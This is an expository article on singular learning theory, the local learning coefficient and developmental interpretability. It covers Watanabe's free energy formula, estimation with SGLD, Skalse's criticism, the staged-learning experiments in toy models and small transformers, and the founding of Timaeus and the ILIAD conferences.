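# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability at the ILIAD conferences

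## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

ILIAD is a yearly conference in Berkeley, California, on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It is largely an unconference, in which participants propose and lead the sessions. The organizers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third one, in August 2026, according to *Announcing ILIADIII AENEID*. That announcement lists singular learning theory (SLT) as its first topic, as did *Announcing ILIAD* in 2024 and *Announcing ILIAD2* in 2025. SLT is a theory of Bayesian statistics developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping a model's training data, which shape the structure that forms inside the model and, through it, what the model does with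 new inputs. If so, alignment researchers would benefit from a theory of how data determine what a network learns. SLT is a candidate because it covers models as redundant as neural networks.

### Parameters, loss and posterior

A neural network turns inputs into outputs, using a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. We write w for this list and d for its length, which can be in the billions. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network predicts with parameters w. The loss landscape is the surface formed by L(w) over all possible values of w. Ordinary training starts at a random point on this surface and moves downhill.

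Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every parameter setting, and then reduces each weight according to how badly that setting predicts the data. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has its prior weight multiplied by exp(−nL). Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives the posterior. With a lot of data, nearly all of the posterior weight is on settings whose loss is very close to the lowest. A region of the loss landscape can therefore gain weight either by having a lower loss or by containing more settings that come close to its lowest loss.

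Classical statistics has an easy way to count those settings, but it works only for "regular" models. In a regular model, different settings never give the same predictions, and every small change to the parameters measurably changes the predictions. The loss is then bowl-shaped around the best setting, and the model's complexity is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

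Neural networks constantly violate these assumptions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, list some of the ways. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. So does doubling the weights into a ReLU, a unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, and halving the weights out of it. If a unit never switches on for any input in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the loss. This freedom to move parameters while the loss hardly changes is called degeneracy. It varies across parameter space, since only some settings keep a unit switched off. A single count of d/2 for the whole model captures neither the degeneracy nor its variation.

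### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from measuring volume. Take a minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss lies within ε of it. In a bowl with d dimensions there is room proportional to √ε in every direction, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2). Watanabe found the law for the general case:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), as ε goes to zero.

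Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains this in terms of information. Once the error is small, halving it again takes about λ more bits of precision in the parameters. A minimum with low λ is simple in the sense that it takes few bits to specify.

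For the two-parameter loss x² + y², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. So m = 1 and λ = 1, which is the classical value d/2.

Now take x²y². This is, up to a constant, the loss of about the smallest two-layer network possible, with one weight x in the first layer and one weight y in the second, when the right output is always zero. The loss vanishes if either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross instead of a point. Keep both weights between −1 and 1. The condition x²y² ≤ ε means that |xy| ≤ √ε, and integrating over the square gives an area of

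4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε).

For small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the area of the disc is about 0.0003 and that of the region around the cross is about 0.22.

The coefficient can fall further without any new minima. Lau and colleagues also give the loss x²y⁴, which has the same cross of minima but is flatter around one arm, so λ = 1/4. For products of even powers like these, each factor x^(2k) gives a candidate value 1/(2k), λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of factors that tie for it. Watanabe saw that Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities, from algebraic geometry, makes this rule general. Under the theory's smoothness assumptions, a suitable change of coordinates turns the loss near its minima into such a product, and the rule then needs a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume. Finding those coordinates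 for a real network is infeasible in general, so the exact value of λ is known for only a few families of models.

### The free energy formula

The volume matters because it enters the posterior. Add up the posterior weight of a region before rescaling, take the logarithm, and flip the sign: that is the region's free energy F, and the posterior favours regions where it is low. Watanabe's formula for large n is

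F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. A rough argument shows where it comes from. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose almost all their weight to the exponential, and the others keep most of theirs. The region's weight is therefore about exp(−nL) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) shrinks like n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the two terms. (The multiplicity adds a smaller correction, −(m−1) log log n.) The real proof is much harder, because the loss on n actual examples wobbles around the average loss that defines λ.

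The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes complexity and grows only logarithmically. In a regular model, λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. In a singular model, λ can be far below d/2, so a huge network can have a much smaller complexity penalty than a regular model with the same number of parameters.

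The loss term grows faster with the number of examples than the λ term, so the region that holds more of the posterior can change. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher than another's and its λ is 5 lower. Based on these two terms alone, the simpler region holds more of the posterior up to about 4,200 examples, and the more accurate region holds more after that. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

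### Measuring it in a trained network

Watanabe's λ describes a whole model together with its data. Someone studying one trained network wants the value at the parameters that training has reached. Lau and colleagues therefore defined the local learning coefficient (LLC), which uses the same volume law but restricts it to a small ball around one parameter setting w₀, such as a checkpoint saved during training. They also found a way to estimate it.

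The estimate rests on a convenient fact. Draw settings near w₀ at random, with weights proportional to exp(−nβL), where β controls how strongly the draw avoids high loss. If volume grows like ε^λ, the settings drawn will have a loss that lies, on average, λ/(nβ) above the minimum. Multiply that excess by nβ and λ comes out:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w₀), with β = 1/log n.

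The choice of β comes from a 2013 result by Watanabe that relates the average loss at that value to the free energy. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 means an LLC of about 72. The LLC is low if perturbing the parameters barely raises the loss.

What remains is to draw the settings. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011 and that looks much like ordinary training with noise:

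1. Start at w₀ and pick a small random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the batch. Move the parameters a little downhill, a little back toward w₀, and a little in a random direction.
3. Repeat for thousands of steps and record the loss at each. Throw away the early records, from before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the rest, subtract the loss at w₀, and multiply by nβ.

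Each sampling step takes roughly as much compute as a training step, so the method works on large networks. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ, the strength of the pull back to w₀, should be weak enough for the sampler to explore the region around the minimum but strong enough to keep it from reaching neighbouring minima. If γ is too large, the estimate mostly reflects the pull rather than the shape of the loss landscape. A step size that is too small makes the estimate too low, and one that is too large makes the sampler diverge. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler finds a point with lower loss than w₀, which can happen with checkpoints from the middle of training because they may not be at a minimum.

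The method also departs from the definition by using a soft pull instead of a ball with a hard edge. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the two give the same coefficient for suitable γ.

### How far to trust the estimates

Deep linear networks can be used to test estimators of the learning coefficient because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for theirs in 2024. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of matrices with nothing in between, so it can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, with 54 to 100 networks in each, and compared their estimates with the formula. The two agreed closely, both at parameter settings known to be optimal and at settings found by ordinary training.

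Lau and colleagues then tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier whose true LLC is unknown. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on test images, even among runs whose training loss had fallen to zero. This is encouraging, but it only supports comparing estimates between similar networks, which is how they recommend using them.

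Hitchcock and Hoogland found a weakness in the check on linear networks. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the optimal parameter settings, but the test measured the LLC at randomly chosen ones, so the formula gave only a lower bound on the correct value. Their July 2025 benchmark fixes this by constructing settings whose exact LLC is known from theory. These include "special" settings, which are as degenerate as possible, and "generic" ones, which are usually less degenerate. The benchmark compares five samplers on these settings, including plain SGLD and two variants, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, that adapt the step size to each parameter.

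Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive variants stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD, partly because it fails obviously when the steps are too large. Plain SGLD, which they also ran on a small language model, can instead return estimates that look plausible but are inaccurate.

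The errors also depend on the degeneracy itself, which is more troubling. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic settings and consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive variants overestimated at generic settings, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Researchers mostly care about whether the LLC goes up or down during training, so an error that changes with the LLC matters more than a constant one would. The test at generic settings also covered only networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding the true LLC of larger ones takes too much compute.

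There is also no theorem guaranteeing that the samplers work here. The existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly, and the loss of a deep linear network violates this. Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test, because their coefficients depend only on the dimension of the set of minima. They therefore have none of the extra flatness found in x²y⁴.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative to the LLC, a related estimate of volume that also applies far from any minimum. It needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still presents the LLC as a measure of a network's effective local complexity.

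### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Researchers disagree about whether SLT explains why neural networks generalize, meaning they do well on unseen data. The argument for this is that the posterior favours settings with low λ, and low λ means simple. Jesse Hoogland titled a January 2023 post "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". In November 2023 Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had worked on generalization before, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which rejects the step from low λ to an explanation of generalization.

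Skalse begins by noting that a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points will probably be useless on new points, while a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits reads new digits well. The network could also have learned a function that fits the training images but gets new ones wrong, so it must have a bias toward simple functions. For a Bayesian learner, that bias comes from the prior and from the map that turns parameters into functions. SLT's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so it is unclear how they could distinguish a learner that generalizes from one that does not.

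Skalse gave the example of a model for polynomials up to x⁴ with 15 parameters, in which the constant is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, the coefficient of x² is a product of three, and so on. Skalse argued that complicated solutions have more free directions around them than simple ones, so this learner would favour the wrong functions. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of the LLC paper, was not sure that the example worked. His doubt seems justified, because when the data determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero. Every polynomial in the family therefore has λ = 5/2, and only the multiplicity differs.

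The general point still holds, though, and Lau and colleagues themselves gave a clearer example in response to Skalse. Let a single parameter w between 0 and 1 mix two functions, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a table of random values. Near w = 1 the loss rises with the square of the distance, so f₁ gets λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 it rises like w¹⁶, so f₂ gets λ = 1/16, and the random table counts as much simpler than f₁. The LLC measures how easily a particular model can arrive at a function, not how short a description the function has. Lau and colleagues think the two may turn out to be connected for neural networks, but leave the question for future work.

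Murfet's reply separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. Here Murfet thinks SLT comes close to an answer, because in Watanabe's theory the expected error on new data is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is a second quantity of Watanabe's, the singular fluctuation. The number of parameters does not appear. The other question is why neural networks, out of all singular models, generalize well in practice. On that Murfet called the existing results "far from resolving" the matter, since nobody knows why λ and ν should be low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse answered that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also accepted the complaint about presentation, having met people at a meeting in Berkeley who believed that SLT had settled the second question.

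Others defended the theory's relevance. Liam Carroll, who had written one of the introductions that Skalse criticized, thought the polynomial model was pathological and expected λ to track ordinary simplicity in real networks. Skalse agreed that it probably does, but argued that the explanation then depends on this extra assumption about networks. In Skalse's own account, which does not need λ, simple functions take up exponentially more of parameter space, and training behaves roughly like picking at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that studying this is itself learning theory for singular models, so it could count as part of SLT.

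A disagreement about finite data remains. Watanabe's formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, where Skalse thought classical theory already explained generalization. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a related objection, that the formula's error could be enormous for a model with very many parameters and a realistic amount of data. Murfet regarded this as a question for experiment. The formula had worked surprisingly well on small data sets in toy models, but whether it would remain useful for large language models was an open question. Murfet was also more worried than Skalse about the difference between Bayesian learning and the gradient descent used to train networks. For the time being, Murfet valued SLT as a way to understand phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for that.

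## Evidence that networks learn in stages, 2023 to early 2025

Murfet already had a plan for using SLT in this way. In July 2023, four months before Skalse's post, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and colleagues published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed to watch the parts of a neural network form during training, whereas most attempts to understand a network's internals try to take apart the finished network. They modeled this approach on developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by following the steps that build it from an embryo. Individual mice differ, but their organs all fit together in the same way, and the researchers hoped that networks, too, share internal structures that form in recognizable steps.

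Studying networks during training was not a new idea, and the 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability credited Naomi Saphra with a very similar proposal. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses the term for a wide range of such work, much of it unrelated to SLT. The 2023 proposal was narrower. Its working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, in SLT's sense, for researchers to understand the network one transition at a time. If so, a tool that detects transitions could show safety researchers when and where to look inside a model, and perhaps when to stop training because something dangerous is forming. In the comments, John Wentworth added that extrapolating from a model's past behaviour fails exactly at these transitions.

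The proposal also lists four ways the plan could fail. Transitions might account for too little of the important structure, or happen so often that nobody could sort through them. Each one might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with the original problem. The structures might also be too isolated from each other to add up to an understanding of the whole.

### When the posterior switches

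The free energy formula gives a general condition for the switch from a simple region to a more accurate one. Say that the accurate region's lowest loss is smaller by ΔL, and its learning coefficient is larger by Δλ. Subtracting its free energy from that of the simple region gives

F(simple) − F(accurate) ≈ n·ΔL − Δλ·log n.

The accurate region therefore wins once n·ΔL exceeds Δλ·log n, or equivalently once n/log n exceeds Δλ/ΔL.

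If ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 10, the posterior switches from the simple region to the accurate one when n/log n exceeds 1,000, which happens near n = 9,100. The switch is abrupt because the difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds. At 8,000 examples the posterior favours the simple region by about 19,000 to 1, and at 10,000 it favours the accurate one by about 2,700 to 1. If the accurate region also has the lower λ, the posterior favours it at every sample size and no switch occurs.

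All of this applies to a Bayesian learner, whose posterior can move from one region to a distant one. Gradient descent moves a single point in small steps, and the formula doesn't imply that this point will visit the regions in the same order, or at all. The 2023 proposal calls the two kinds of transition "a priori different", but argues that they are connected because the same landscape shapes both. It conjectures that most of the sudden changes people had seen in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense.

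Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who considers the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, wrote in a later review of the proposal that this link is one of two key pieces missing from SLT. Exact Bayesian inference takes far too much computation to run on a real network, so a theory of it does not automatically apply to practical algorithms. *You Are What You Eat* similarly concedes that gradient descent need not find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior, but argues that SLT has still been a useful guide in experiments.

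### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports the first of these experiments, on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network has 18 parameters and is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the design in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

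The network assigns each input an arrow in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points, where the loss surface is level. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs and has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because the sixth arrow constrains three parameters that were free before, and each adds 1/2.

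With these values, the formula above puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term for the prior, which gives the hexagon less weight because its parameters are larger. This raised the prediction by about a third, to 601. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten data sets of each size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. So the theory predicted the switch well, but only with the prior term included.

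Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss stayed on plateaus at the values of known polygons and dropped suddenly from one to the next, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each drop. The Bayesian theory predicts this order, from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. The researchers proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that whenever gradient descent moves from one such solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. Their free energy calculations supported this for all the transitions they saw in training except two, for which the result was inconclusive.

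However, the study did not clearly show the same transition in both gradient descent and the posterior samples. Gradient descent never went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the switch that the posterior samples showed most clearly. It did go from a kind of square to the pentagon, but the predicted Bayesian switch between those two is near 380 examples, and below 400 it was hard to tell which polygon a posterior sample belonged to. Transitions during gradient descent were also fairly rare. In one set of 30 runs, which all started near a square to make transitions easier to see, only about a quarter had any.

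### A dispute over the term

Also in October 2023, Hoogland and others launched Timaeus, a research organization built around this agenda. In the comments on *Announcing Timaeus*, a reader asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. People often use the term for any S-shaped loss curve, in which the loss stays level, falls quickly and levels off again. Physicists use it more narrowly, to mean that the state that minimizes some kind of energy changes. The reader wanted people to say which meaning they intended, because the claim in the physics sense needs evidence beyond the shape of a curve.

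Another, more ordinary explanation for many of these curves is that several components may be useful only in combination. For example, if a prediction depends on the product of two small weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first. Once they are large enough, each speeds up the other's growth and the loss falls fast.

Timaeus responded by distinguishing two meanings of "phase transition". A Bayesian phase transition is the switch derived above, and it fits the definition from statistical physics. A dynamical transition occurs within a single training run, when the run moves from the influence of one critical point to that of another. Timaeus accepted that the Bayesian kind was "not established yet" outside toy networks, but was reasonably confident that it exists there. Both sides thought that simple cases of components working together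 are dynamical transitions and probably Bayesian ones too. The ordinary explanation therefore doesn't rule out the one from SLT, but an S-shaped curve on its own isn't evidence for SLT.

In February 2024, Timaeus reported that the transitions it was finding in larger networks were "not necessarily fast" when measured in training steps, so its researchers had started calling them developmental stages (Timaeus, 2024).

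### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found these stages in two small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They first released their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. One transformer, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, solved regression problems. Each problem was a list of inputs and answers produced by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next answer. In-context learning, which means using the earlier part of an input to predict the rest, helps with both tasks.

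Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it flattened. This gave five stages for each network. They then measured what changed in each stage.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts from the current token alone | Steps 0–1,000: ignores the examples and predicts zero |
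| 2 | Steps 900–6,500: learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position | Steps 1,000–40,000: learns to use the examples |
| 3 | Steps 6,500–8,500: previous-token heads begin to form | Steps 40,000–126,000: many weights near the output shrink to zero, and predictions get worse for unusually large inputs |
| 4 | Steps 8,500–17,000: induction heads form | Steps 126,000–320,000: the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
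| 5 | After step 17,000: no significant change found | After step 320,000: no significant change found |

The heads in the table are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It depends on previous-token heads, which store information at each token about the one before it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described this mechanism in 2022, so its appearance at a boundary drawn from the LLC alone is a meaningful check on that boundary.

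According to the companion post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, many of the stages do not show up as plateaus in the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starting points. In the regression model, more common measures of the loss landscape's curvature showed no clear boundaries between stages. However, the researchers drew the boundaries first and looked for matching changes afterwards, which makes it easier to find a match by chance.

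The theory also fits these networks less well than it fits the toy model. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a language model partway through training is not near one. The companion post calls using the LLC there "a slight sleight of hand" and says it isn't clear that tracking it over training is justified. The post's working hypothesis is that the network is at a critical point for some part of the data.

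The LLC also falls in the third stage of the language model and the third and fourth stages of the regression model, whereas every switch in the derivation above raises it. The formula allows a move to a lower λ at the same loss, since that would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theory of such stages as an open problem. In the regression model, the shrinking weights probably explain part of the fall, because they make the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues have no comparable explanation for the language model.

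Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, but left it to future work to establish that one causes the other. The word "drives" in their paper's title therefore overstates their results. A later version has the more accurate title *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

Timaeus concluded in February 2024 that enough important structure forms in stages to make developmental interpretability viable. But neither study measured what share of a network's structure forms this way, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC of a whole network to show only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning. The first of the four ways to fail was therefore still possible.

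### Finding where the change happens

These two studies were public when ILIAD 2024 met, and two more followed. The first of the later studies addressed a limitation of the LLC, which, when measured for a whole network, can show that something changed without showing where. In October 2024, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues returned to the two-layer language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and refined the measurement in two ways. They could let the sampler move only the weights of one attention head, with the rest of the network fixed, and they could measure the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the training data.

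The LLC curves of the different heads look alike early in training and separate later. Wang and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the curves, and it sorted the heads into the same types they had found by examining what each head does. In the second layer, heads with a low LLC mostly follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with a high LLC have memorized more short sequences of tokens. In this small network, a low λ therefore roughly corresponds to a short description, though Skalse complained that it need not.

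The most convincing result is a testable prediction about the network's two induction heads, which finished training with nearly the same LLC. When Wang and colleagues measured the LLC on code, one head had a much higher value, so they predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at the text on which the network's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, that text had more punctuation and special characters.

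The curves also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. Heads in the first layer first memorize simple token sequences. Around the end of the third stage, they start to forget some of these and pass information to heads in the second layer, which learn harder sequences. One second-layer head matches closing brackets to opening ones. When the researchers disrupted the signal this head receives from the first layer, its predictions late in training got worse for nested brackets but changed little for simple pairs. This dependence appeared about when the LLC curves had suggested it would.

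Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so Wang and colleagues relied only on the order of their estimates, not the values. Hitchcock and Hoogland's later benchmark gives some reason for caution even about the order, because Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD as their sampler. The checks that don't use the LLC, such as disabling attention heads, are therefore better evidence.

### A general solution that gives way to memorization

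In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (January 2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues compared two known solutions and tested whether loss and complexity explain why a network moves from one to the other. None of the transformer experiments above had done this. They used similar regression problems and transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each input contained 16 examples of a hidden rule with eight coefficients. They trained separate networks on fixed lists of M rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, plus one network on inputs that each had a fresh rule.

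A network can solve such problems well in two ways. It can memorize the list of rules and average them, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples so far. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training data but fails on new rules. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the coefficients from the examples and penalizes large ones. Ridge regression doesn't use the list, so it works for new rules too.

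Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended close to the memorizing solution. Those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. Networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved toward the memorizing solution, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this earlier in 2024 and suggested that networks tend toward simple solutions, but that alone doesn't explain why a network would later move away from one.

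Carroll and colleagues explain it with the free energy formula. When the list is short, memorizing it is both more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so training goes straight to memorizing. As the list grows, memorizing it requires a more complex solution and improves accuracy less, and both changes delay the switch from ridge regression to memorizing. In the example with Δλ = 10, shrinking ΔL from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the switch from about 9,100 examples to about 117,000. With a long enough list, training ends before the switch happens.

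This explanation implies that the LLC of the memorizing solution should rise with M and overtake that of ridge regression at about the M where networks start to take the detour. The estimates from fully trained networks fit this prediction. Above 32 rules, however, the LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising, although a longer list should take more information to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had only partly learned the memorizing solution.

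Other explanations remain possible. For a related classification task, Nguyen and Reddy proposed in 2024 that networks learn the general method faster than they memorize. Carroll and colleagues see their account as higher-level and think it should also apply to other tasks, but their experiment doesn't test the two explanations against each other. It also doesn't cover grokking, in which a network memorizes first and later finds a simpler general solution. They think smaller terms in the free energy might explain grokking.

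Timaeus (2025) counted the study among those that verify key predictions of SLT, while noting that such work had not yet shown whether the techniques would scale to the largest models or make AI safer. One prediction failed, however. A Bayesian learner should always stop using ridge regression eventually, because any gain in accuracy comes to outweigh a fixed difference in complexity, but the networks with 362 or more rules never stopped. They may have needed longer training or more capacity, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here. Carroll and colleagues could not determine which.

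## From the 2023 workshops to the first ILIAD conference

Most of the researchers behind these experiments were already working together by the end of 2023, more than half a year before the first ILIAD conference. The idea of using SLT for alignment came from Murfet, according to the group's proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to fund. Seminars at metauni, an online learning community Murfet had founded, led to a first sketch of the idea, the "SLT for Alignment Plan". Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then introduced SLT to alignment researchers in a series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research first appears. Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, also published an interview with Murfet in February 2023.

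### The Berkeley workshop of June 2023

The group's first conference ran from June 19 to July 2, 2023, in two parts. The announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, describes the first week as an online introduction for anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. The lectures covered SLT and the subjects it draws on, such as thermodynamics and algebraic geometry. Other sessions introduced alignment and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network uses.

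For the second week, the participants met in person at an inn in Berkeley. The organizers planned research talks, open discussion and a close look at the mathematics of the toy model of superposition, the small network whose polygons Chen and colleagues later analysed. They also set aside a weekend for a hackathon on new tools based on SLT. They wanted alignment researchers to learn the theory and start working with people who already knew it.

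The announced speakers included Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, the Melbourne statistician Susan Wei and Shaowei Lin. Lin also publicized the meeting on the blog of the Topos Institute, which hosted the first week's live stream. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that understanding the knowledge and computation inside an AI system "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that significant progress on alignment would probably require breakthroughs in this area.

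About 140 people took part in the workshop online and 40 in person. One lecture presented preliminary work on the toy model. The July 2023 proposal for the developmental interpretability research programme came out of this meeting.

One participant left the Berkeley workshop still thinking that mathematics was almost useless for alignment, a view they had long held because deep learning had resisted so many theories. In *My hopes for alignment*, they credit a result by Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky) and Dmitry Vaintrob with changing their mind. The pair found that some of SLT's predictions held "with spooky accuracy" in a network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

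That result came out of the new community, since Panickssery and Vaintrob did the work for a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. A year later, in an interview with Daniel Filan, Hoogland cited it as a very clean example of the learning coefficient changing with the size of the task a network has to memorize (Filan (2024), in *38.2*).

### Later meetings and the founding of Timaeus

The Melbourne hackathon was one of three further meetings that autumn. In September, the group held a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam. In November, it held a seven-day conference in Oxford with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan (Timaeus, 2024). A two-day programme followed, in which senior researchers learned about long-term open problems in one part of the agenda. The call for participants, *Apply now for the 2023 developmental interpretability*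 (2023), said applicants did not need to master all the mathematics beforehand. It recommended the recorded Berkeley lectures and an introduction to SLT by Liam Carroll, who had published it in parts just before and during the Berkeley workshop.

Timaeus was announced on October 22, between the Melbourne and Oxford meetings.

Hoogland became executive director of Timaeus. Stan van Wingerden, who like Hoogland had studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet stayed at the University of Melbourne, but Timaeus credited him with establishing the research agenda, and the Manifund proposal includes him as a fourth member of the core team.

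The new organization also named collaborators from outside alignment, including a mathematical physicist and a neuroscientist. It thought alignment had too few senior researchers and hoped SLT would help established scientists enter the field. One of these collaborators, the Amsterdam mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur, was later first author of *You Are What You Eat*.

Timaeus started with a grant of $142,000 through Manifund, though Timaeus (2025) later gave the initial budget as $145,000. One of the main funders was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had supervised Hoogland in MATS, an alignment training programme, and now advised Timaeus. In its proposal, Timaeus asked for six months' funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. The group planned to finish its analysis of the toy model, do something similar for induction heads, and look for phase transitions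 in other networks whose inner workings were already partly known. The group expected "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years".

The proposal also included a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. The group thought this risk was low for the first year but was less confident about the longer term. Outreach carried a similar risk, because scientists who came to work on alignment might advance AI in general. Timaeus answered that scientists would take an interest in AI anyway as its dangers became more visible. When a reader asked about its publication policy, Timaeus said it would decide for each project whether to publish.

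By February 2024, Timaeus had six people and enough money to last until October. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and said that it mainly lacked senior researchers who could lead projects. In a follow-up appeal on Manifund, Timaeus asked for $670,000 and raised $80,680, according to Manifund's *Final update and close-out* (2026). Other funders, including the UK AI Security Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, covered the remaining costs, but Timaeus did not try to complete all four projects it had proposed. Its finances had improved a lot by February 2025, when it had a staff of eight and about $2.5 million for the year.

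### The organizers and programme of ILIAD 2024

In June 2024, Gietelink Oldenziel and Nora Ammann (2024), another alignment researcher, announced ILIAD. Gietelink Oldenziel was still posting on LessWrong on behalf of Timaeus, including a job advertisement that July and progress reports in February 2024 and February 2025. The two projects therefore shared an organizer, which may help explain why SLT had a prominent place at ILIAD from the start. In November 2023 he had also written about the future of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, which became another of ILIAD's tracks.

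Timaeus lists ILIAD 2024 among its events, and Hoogland mentioned the conference to Filan when describing how Timaeus used events to reach other researchers. Neither source says that Timaeus ran or paid for it.

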